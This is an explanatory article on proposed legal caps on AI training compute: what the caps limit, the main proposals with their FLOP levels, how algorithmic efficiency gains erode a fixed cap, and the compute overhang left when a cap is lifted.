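# Hard caps on AI compute and how they respond to change

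## What a compute cap limits, and which caps have been proposed

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that developers may use to build or run artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both computing power and the work that machines do with it. These AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which developers adjust using large amounts of data. Developers of the most capable networks have used more and more computation to do this, and since 2023 several researchers and campaigners have urged governments to set a maximum. No general cap appears to have ever been in force.

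The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures total compute, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times more, so 10^27 is a thousand times 10^24.

### Training, inference and R&D compute

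Training compute is all the computation used to make one model. Inference compute is used to run the model afterwards, each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. R&D compute is all the computation a company uses to develop models, including the final training run of a released model and the trial runs and experiments before it.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. It had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and a smaller part to final training runs. If these outside estimates are roughly right, a cap on the size of a training run directly limits only a modest share of a leading developer's compute.

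For a language model there is a simple rule for estimating training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. In training, each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: about two (one multiplication and one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training program works out how to correct the error.

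The developer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. The estimate is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This agrees with the rounded figure of 3 × 10^24 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high, so the formula needs a rule about which parameters to count.

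An inspector with access to the hardware can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours they ran and the fraction of peak speed they reached. Outsiders often lack the inputs for either method. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of language models from their benchmark scores. That is reasonable for a survey, but a regulator enforcing a cap would need the developer's records, because a developer who got high scores from little compute would otherwise appear to have exceeded the cap.

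### Caps, thresholds and taxes

A hard cap, in the strict sense, is a limit that nobody may exceed at any price and that has no built-in way to change. It often appears alongside a threshold, above which a developer may proceed but has duties such as reporting a run or testing the model. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes both in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would require developers to report models above 10^25 FLOP and would forbid anything above 10^27. The thresholds now in European and American law impose such duties but do not forbid anything based on size alone.

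A cap on compute sets the maximum quantity in advance, but the government does not know what it will cost developers to stay under it. With a tax, the government would set a charge per unit, and the total would depend on how much compute developers still chose to buy.

An adjustable cap is a limit with a stated rule or procedure for changing it. Writers on the subject use "hard" loosely. Aguirre calls for "hard limits" and in the same proposal makes them "adjustable as appropriate". Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, would let an international body revise their proposed limits and allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Such limits are hard in the sense that no developer can pay to exceed them. None of the main proposals is a hard cap by the strict definition, because their writers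 all expected the limit to change.

A cap is binding when it keeps compute use below what it would otherwise be, and slack when it does not. For example, a limit of 10^27 FLOP per training run is slack in any year when nobody wants to train above 10^26 FLOP.

### Why compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for restricting hardware rather than the other inputs to AI that governments could in principle restrict: data, algorithms, and the people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is out. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can refuse to let others use it, and while one developer is using it another cannot.

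Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. In an example from Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An inspector can count chips and use their specifications to calculate what they can do. Chips also come from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of them, and the American company Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use. Those market shares are based on data from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues warn that they could change.

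A compute cap matters because a model's capabilities depend a good deal on its training compute. Broad measures of performance improve smoothly as training compute grows, although ability at a particular task can arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Developers do have to plan the compute for a large run before it starts, so a regulator can refuse a run based on its FLOP count before the model exists.

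Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and he concedes that a cap would probably not prevent disruptive human-level systems unless it were quite low. Some dangerous narrow models take little compute to train. Satellite pictures can show a data centre but not which programs it runs. Better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year.

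Sastry and colleagues disagreed widely among themselves about which controls would be desirable, so they also shouldn't be read as advocating a cap. They advised policymakers to leave small-scale computing alone. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring above 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They defend this threshold by arguing that individuals rarely own so many chips, but it is far below the industrial scale at which the argument from visibility is strongest.

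### What can be capped

Most proposals limit the total FLOP used in **a single training run**. The developer does the first count because it has the logs. Under the MIRI agreement, an international technical body would check that count. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the body would receive the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run.

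How strict a cap is depends partly on how the law defines compute. Chips perform low-precision arithmetic faster than high-precision arithmetic, so the law has to specify which kind of operation it counts. Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw total, whichever is higher. The law also has to define where a training run ends, because a developer could train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and report only the small model's compute. Aguirre prevents this by adding the compute used to train the large model to the small model's total, along with the compute for fine-tuning and data preparation. He does not count trial models that a person examined and discarded. A limit of 10^27 under his rules is therefore somewhat tighter than the same limit applied to training compute as developers usually report it.

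**The speed at which a system runs.** A training cap doesn't limit how many chips an owner can use to run a finished model. Aguirre also proposes limiting the rate at which a system computes its outputs to 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. To measure this, the chips in large clusters would report their use to a remote "governor" and would need its regular permission to keep running.

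**A company's total R&D compute.** A cap on each training run doesn't limit how many runs a company can do. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity OpenAI used in December 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, with a range from 1.25 to 2.2 million. If half of that capacity did R&D at 40 percent of peak speed, it would perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for ten runs at Aguirre's limit or ten thousand at MIRI's. A cap on yearly R&D compute would cover all those runs and the company's experiments. This total is hard to measure because auditors would need wide access inside the company to separate research jobs from service to customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes limiting R&D compute indirectly, through minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for published safety research.

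**Chips.** Caps on chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the chips' speed. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep the chips they have, but any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The low threshold makes sense as a backstop for the limit on training, because 16 H100s running at full speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Real runs fall well short of full speed, so both would take longer. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those of about 10,000. To find smaller ones, governments would depend on sales records, compulsory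 reporting and police work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes controls on hardware, including a "Compute Pause Button" that would cut off access to computing resources for dangerous training runs.

A limit on chips affects far more than the companies that build the leading models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the AI labs of Google and Meta had, as a first guess, another 15 percent. Companies use much of the rest to recommend videos, sort advertisements or serve cloud customers.

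A cap on **a country's imports** limits the flow of new chips into the country. The exporting government counts the chips through licences and customs records, and can weight each one by its performance. The cap does not cover chips already in the country, chips made there, or chips abroad that its firms rent over the internet.

**Electricity.** The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. Utilities already meter power and planning authorities issue permits for the sites, so the limit could be checked without inspecting the computers. But without inspection, power is a coarse measure, because a gigawatt can be used to train a new model or serve an old one. The amount of compute per gigawatt also changes. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold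 from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold.

### The main proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known early demand for a cap in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* magazine in March 2023. Over a thousand people had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he thought this was too little. He called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use in training, which governments would lower as training methods became more efficient, but he gave no number. The ceiling was part of a moratorium on large training runs that he wanted to be "indefinite and worldwide", a phrase that Data Center Dynamics quoted in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

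Later that year Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, and a co-author turned the idea into a draft treaty with two levels. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, including military ones. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. Aguirre's essay followed in March 2025 and the MIRI agreement in November 2025.

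| Proposal | Date | What it limits | Level | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | Compute for training any one system | No figure; falls over time | Prevent superhuman AI, which he expects would kill everyone |
| Miotti's draft treaty | November 2023 | Compute used to develop a system | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation from 10^21 | Reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI until states can control it |
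| Aguirre | March 2025 | Total compute behind a model's output; running speed | Ban above 10^27 FLOP and above 10^20 FLOP/s; reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Prevent runaway superintelligence; backstop for liability and safety rules |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | Training runs; further training of existing models; unmonitored chip clusters | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training; approval and monitoring from 10^22; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in registered, monitored sites | Postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, possibly for decades |

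Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, largely because the two caps have different purposes. Aguirre wants his to rule out superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It can be high because he would regulate the systems below it in other ways. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from highly capable, general and autonomous systems, and would later add licensing.

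Scher and colleagues do not rely on such a second line of defense. They argue that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal, while setting it too low would only mean forgoing benefits. So they chose a level at which existing models appear safe and left a margin for better algorithms. They also propose restrictions on AI research, reasoning that capabilities could keep rising through better methods if only compute were limited. Their separate limit on further training applies to models that already exist. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models' parameters had been published, so governments could not recall them, but they could stop anyone from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

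### The levels beside actual training runs

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's public figures as of September 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bans in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement begin at 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of that. Even DeepSeek-V3, which cost far less to train than the leading American models, used three times that limit. The cap would have restricted leading developers immediately in the year either proposal was made. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), industry analyses put the leading models above 10^25 FLOP from March 2023 onward. Under the MIRI agreement, people could keep using existing models, but the next general-purpose model would have to be trained with a small fraction of the compute used for its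 predecessors.

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. He deliberately set it above every existing model, and allowed that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a larger or smaller number. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles in a little over five months. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, a model would have passed the cap around the end of 2025.

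It is hard to tell whether any developer has done a training run of 10^27 operations. In September 2025, RAND's forecasters were still predicting whether a run of that size would happen before June 2027, and a year later Grok 4 was still the largest run that Epoch AI could estimate. Developers may have moved their compute to other uses, such as experiments and inference. Or they may just no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs, in which case a 10^27 cap could already be binding without outsiders being able to tell.

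## How technical progress loosens a fixed cap

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, because they keep finding better training methods and data. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual way to measure this. Researchers estimate the factor by which the training compute needed to match an earlier model has fallen, then multiply a developer's physical compute by that factor. The result is effective compute, the amount the developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with the older methods.

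If C is the cap in FLOP and methods become g times more efficient each year, the effective compute that the law allows after t years is

E(t) = C × g^t

With g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows as much effective compute after two years as a cap of 9 × 10^24 would have allowed at the start. Without any cap, effective compute also grows because chips improve and companies buy more of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies all three factors and gets about 10× a year, which it calls a conservative estimate. A binding cap on training FLOP stops the growth from chips and spending but not the growth from g.

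A regulator who wanted to hold the permitted capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap. If C(t) is the cap in year t, the effective compute under it is C(t) × g^t. Setting this equal to the starting value C(0) gives the schedule

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

The same arithmetic shows how long a fixed cap keeps out a model that is now far above it. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is 500 times the limit of 10^24 in the MIRI agreement. After t years, an equally capable model would need 5 × 10^26 / g^t FLOP. This falls to the limit when g^t = 500, so t = ln 500 / ln g.

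| Yearly gain g | Years until a model that now needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP fits under 10^24 | Cap that holds capability constant after one year, starting from 10^24 | Years until that falling cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

The last column matters because lowering the cap only works while inspectors can detect the runs it forbids, and monitoring under the MIRI agreement starts at 10^22 FLOP. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if technical progress reached the point where one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

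The formula assumes that g is the same every year, at every scale of training, and however strict the cap is. All of these assumptions are doubtful.

### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8×, per year. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through problems.

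Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models and a broader measure of ability. They placed 179 models on a single scale using scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of using more compute with an unchanged recipe, and b rises when the recipe improves. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each generation. Across the three, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that improvement through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

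The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Two of the Llama generations imply gains of 4× and 5× a year, while the other implies 20×, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1× to 50×.

They also calculated how fast models would improve if training compute stopped growing. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Using the central estimate, a cap that froze training compute would slow progress by a little less than half, as long as methods kept improving at the same rate.

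The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, the MIRI agreement's lead author, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a composite index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16× a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60×.

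Each line has few points, and the rates for individual scores run from about 2× to 30,000× a year, partly because an inefficient model may be the first to reach a score. Grok 3 was the first at one level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Scher points out that nobody made a tenfold advance in that week. He treats 16× and 60× as results of the method, and his overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. One critic disagreed more with the evidence than with the rate, calling the method unreliable but still predicting a fall of about 13× over the next year for one level of ability.

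The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Scher's figures include gains from post-training and from copying stronger models, which the 3× figure leaves out. His index also gives weight to recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, that nobody was training for in 2023. Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks without improving them as much elsewhere, which would make progress look faster than it is.

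The 3× estimate is also statistically shaky because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have biased the estimate badly, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the estimate, calls the criticism potentially devastating. Its author's own guess, counting post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×.

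Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, differ in many details. But if efficiency improved 10× a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, and design changes seem unlikely to account for so much, according to the Epoch AI essay. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to text written by other models, and the leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data. If so, restricting research on network designs would not stop much of the progress that weakens a cap.

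### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher separates two kinds of progress that g can describe. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for something models can already do. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best ability achievable with a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is much harder to measure because it depends on what developers in an earlier year could have built with far more compute than they had.

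Catch-up should be faster because a follower already knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. A follower can also train on the leading model's outputs (distillation). This makes an existing level of ability easier to reach but, as the Epoch AI essay notes, does not by itself take a developer past that level. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that advances at the frontier have come mainly from more training compute, and that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier.

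The right value of g therefore depends on where the cap is. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers would start with hundreds of times less compute than the largest existing models used. If the law let them learn from those models' outputs, Scher's rates could be a fair guide to how soon they would catch up. After that, they would have no stronger model to copy, and progress would continue at the slower frontier rate. A cap of 10^27 FLOP, like Aguirre's, is above every outside estimate of an existing model's compute, so the frontier rate would apply from the start.

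Developers also differ in efficiency, which a single g does not capture. The "Secret Sauce" study finds that the compute needed for a given capability varies by a factor of up to 61 between developers. At g = 3, that is equivalent to almost four years of progress. A regulator who based a cap on an average developer would allow the most efficient one to reach a much higher capability than intended.

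Catch-up also spreads abilities to people who own little hardware. Based on open models that run on a personal computer, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that whatever the leading models can do is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Those open models may have taken large clusters to train, so the finding doesn't mean that anyone could train them at home. But a cap on training doesn't affect copies people already have.

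### What a count of training compute leaves out

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. It scores 2.65 on the scale built by Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, because OpenAI focused on expanding post-training on a smaller model. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, estimates that a GPT-5 that followed this pattern would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone. Aguirre's cap would have stopped OpenAI from scaling up any further in this way, but it would not have affected the GPT-5 that OpenAI built.

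**Post-training** is easy to leave out of the count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended measuring only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and that recounting is impractical because many companies fine-tune the same model. They also reported that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5× to 20× increase in training compute. The case for ignoring post-training has weakened since 2024 because developers now spend heavily on it. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests counting everything developers do to improve a model before release, including producing synthetic data. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training addresses the same gap.

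Distillation can hide a lot of compute if the law, unlike Aguirre's rules, doesn't count the larger model's total. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from but took only 3 percent as much compute to train. If the law counted only DistilBERT's own training run, the recorded compute would be more than thirty times lower than the original model's.

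Developers can also raise a finished model's performance by **running it for longer**. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a cap on training doesn't cover this computation. Scher tested such models at their highest effort, so part of the efficiency gain he measured comes from moving computation from training to inference. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says that governments might have to monitor inference if running models for longer made them dangerous. He adds that this monitoring might be manageable if the dangerous uses took so much compute that only large, already monitored clusters could run them. He is more worried about methods for training one model across many small sites, each of which would be legal on its own.

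### Whether a cap would slow the progress that erodes it

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict enough cap might reduce g. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or the models they were based on. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models when they were released and their developers had described their training in unusual detail.

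For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used. The original experiments on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these needed many chips to test.

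Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. Roughly half would still have been possible if each research project had been allowed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP. The share was also about half if researchers were limited to eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Both limits are far stricter than any cap in the main proposals, and the first is a thousandth of MIRI's limit on training.

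The counts could be wrong in either direction. The papers leave out failed experiments, and many ideas needed larger tests later before anyone trusted them. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, and might have looked for ideas that need little compute to test. The sample leaves out post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept secret.

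Innovation also requires more compute over time. Among projects that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5× a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the median project would need about 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett acknowledges that a cap at that level might slow progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a different reason to think that a cap would hold back progress. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. This is far less than the 22,000× gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

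They found a much larger effect when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8× at a modest level of accuracy to 29× at a higher one. When they extrapolated to 2023 along the growth trend in notable models' compute, they could account for a total gain of 3,360×. They attributed 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales.

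If they are right, part of the measured g came from the growth of compute itself. Developers who could not enlarge their training runs would no longer get the extra gains that come with scale, so a fixed cap would erode more slowly than the historical rates suggest. But the evidence is thin at the scales that matter. According to the Epoch AI essay, the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23.

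The two studies are compatible. Barnett measured how much compute it takes to show in a paper that an idea works, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the scale at which the benefits appear. Under a cap, researchers could keep producing ideas with little compute but would have trouble telling which ones work at a large scale. Someone who helped train GPT-4.5 has said that many improvements look good in small tests and then fail in big ones.

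The closest thing to a real test is the period around GPT-5, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. It suggests that g stays well above 1 even when training runs stop growing. However, the leading companies were still adding chips quickly and using many of them for experiments, which they could keep doing under a limit on single training runs but not under a limit on total R&D compute.

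### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why nobody can yet say how much compute a superintelligence would take. Developers' scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors on text fall as its training compute grows. Those errors are hard to translate into real abilities, and the formulas assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

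MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is a little below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, so the margin it left for better methods may be small. After two years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 with current methods if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), or 2.6 × 10^26 if it grows 16-fold each year (g = 16).

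Once the agreement was in force, MIRI's plan would rely mainly on keeping g close to 1. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only methods that predated the agreement, and governments would restrict research into new ones. MIRI describes this as gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the old methods, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with new methods developed illegally.

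The second gamble depends on restrictions that would be hard to enforce. Barnett's 2026 paper argues that governments would probably need them for any restraint lasting more than a few months. It also warns that states may refuse to open secret research programmes to inspectors, and that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. However, few people can currently advance the leading methods, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention.

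One reader of the MIRI proposal objected that its limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters was needlessly strict. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second and would take almost 2,000 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Since models trained with that much compute had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing about 64 chips. Even if training methods became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would take about 50 years to match the leading models.

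MIRI replied that the two sides were measuring against different limits. Sixteen chips running at full speed would take two years to reach the agreement's own limit. MIRI thinks such a long run might be detected, though it concedes that governments probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably.

The erosion formula also weakens the objection. At g = 3, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, and after a little over six years the 2,000 years would shrink to two. Assuming only a tenfold gain over half a century makes sense if the restrictions on research succeed almost completely, but then the larger cluster would be much less dangerous.

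### Fixed thresholds as a first filter

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk well enough to be used in regulation, and warned that thresholds based on it could soon become obsolete. MIRI cites her work for several weaknesses it acknowledges in its own proposal: better data and methods can make a small model more capable than a large one, the effects of post-training and inference are uncertain, and questions remain about how to count FLOP.

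Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and to base the developer's obligations mainly on the results. A rough measure is good enough for this purpose if regulators can calculate it cheaply before training starts and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, if regulators could drop any that proved unnecessary.

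Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute threshold as a filter, every new model would need an expensive test for dangerous abilities, which large companies could afford but startups could not. Alternatives such as the number of users can only be measured after release. Some critics say that reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and ability. The article responds that regulators could also count other kinds of compute, or include any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

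This defence works much better for a threshold than for a hard cap. A developer whose harmless model crosses a threshold only has to pay for some tests, whereas a hard cap forbids the model whatever tests show. The two may also need to move in opposite directions. Transformer would raise the threshold whenever a new generation of models proved safe, so that only the largest developers had to run the tests. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower a threshold, because better methods make smaller models more capable, and a reason to raise it, because those methods also bring many more developers within its scope. Under the formula, a cap meant to hold capability constant can only be lowered.

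A law could avoid a separate schedule of reductions by stating its limit in effective compute. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk than raw FLOP, but much harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is that g is uncertain. The Epoch AI essay's interval runs from 2× to 50× a year. Over three years, a regulator using the low end would cut the permitted FLOP by a factor of 8, while one using the high end would cut it by a factor of 125,000.

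## What builds up under a cap and what happens when it is lifted

Suppose a government limits every training run to the size of the largest one so far. Chip companies keep selling faster chips, cloud companies keep building data centres for their customers, and researchers keep finding better methods. After a few years, a leading developer could do a far larger run than the law allows. The overhang is the gap between what developers could build without the cap and what it allows. If the government repeals the cap, or developers find a way around it, they may cover several years of growth in a much shorter time.

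### A worked example

If the largest training run would have grown by a factor of u each year without a cap, and the cap rises by a factor of r each year, the gap after t years is

gap = (u / r)^t

For a flat cap, r = 1. Epoch AI estimates that u is about 5, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives 4.5. With u = 5, the gap after two years is 25-fold under a flat cap and about 6-fold, or (5/2)^2, under a cap that doubles every year.

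These figures are upper bounds, because a cap makes chips and research less profitable and so reduces investment in both. The last two columns of the table show the gap if what developers could build grew only 3× a year under the cap. The 3× rate is an illustration, because nobody has measured the effect.

| Years under the cap | Flat cap | Cap doubling yearly | Flat cap, slower investment | Cap doubling yearly, slower investment |
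|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.3 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 125 | 16 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 98 | 243 | 7.6 |

If developers caught up completely in the year after a two-year flat cap ended, their largest run would grow 125-fold in that year instead of the usual fivefold. After the rising cap, it would grow about 31-fold.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the biggest runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs. At 5× a year, that would take a little under six years, after which the gap under a flat cap would stop growing.

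Whether better methods add to the jump depends on what the law limits. Under a cap on compute, developers can immediately use each new method in runs of the permitted size, so they already have those gains when the cap ends. A halt to all training, or a ban on models above a certain capability, also holds back these gains. If methods improve 3× a year, a two-year halt would leave a gap in effective compute of up to 225-fold (25 × 9).

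### Time in the critical window

In June 2026 Felipe Calero argued in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a slowdown should be judged by the level of AI capability at which it adds time. He describes a "critical window", a range of capability just short of the dangerous level, where preparation is most useful. Researchers worried about losing control of AI could then experiment on models close to the dangerous kind and use AI to help. If the danger is unemployment, the window might open when the first jobs disappear and politicians become willing to act.

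A short pause well before the window adds no time inside it. Suppose compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, so effective compute grows 15× a year. If the window covers a 225-fold increase in effective compute, developers cross it in two years without restrictions. If they halt training for six months beforehand and catch up before they reach the window, they still cross it in two years. If they catch up in a single jump as they enter it, they cross it in 18 months, so the pause has made things worse.

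A cap that stays in force throughout the window adds time. Under a cap that doubles every year, effective compute grows 6× a year and the crossing takes three years. Under a flat cap, only methods improve, and the crossing takes almost five years. But the flat cap could leave a gap of about 2,800-fold at the end, compared with about 16-fold under the rising cap. Calero prefers the rising cap to a complete pause in capabilities. A flat cap falls between the two, because capability keeps growing under it.

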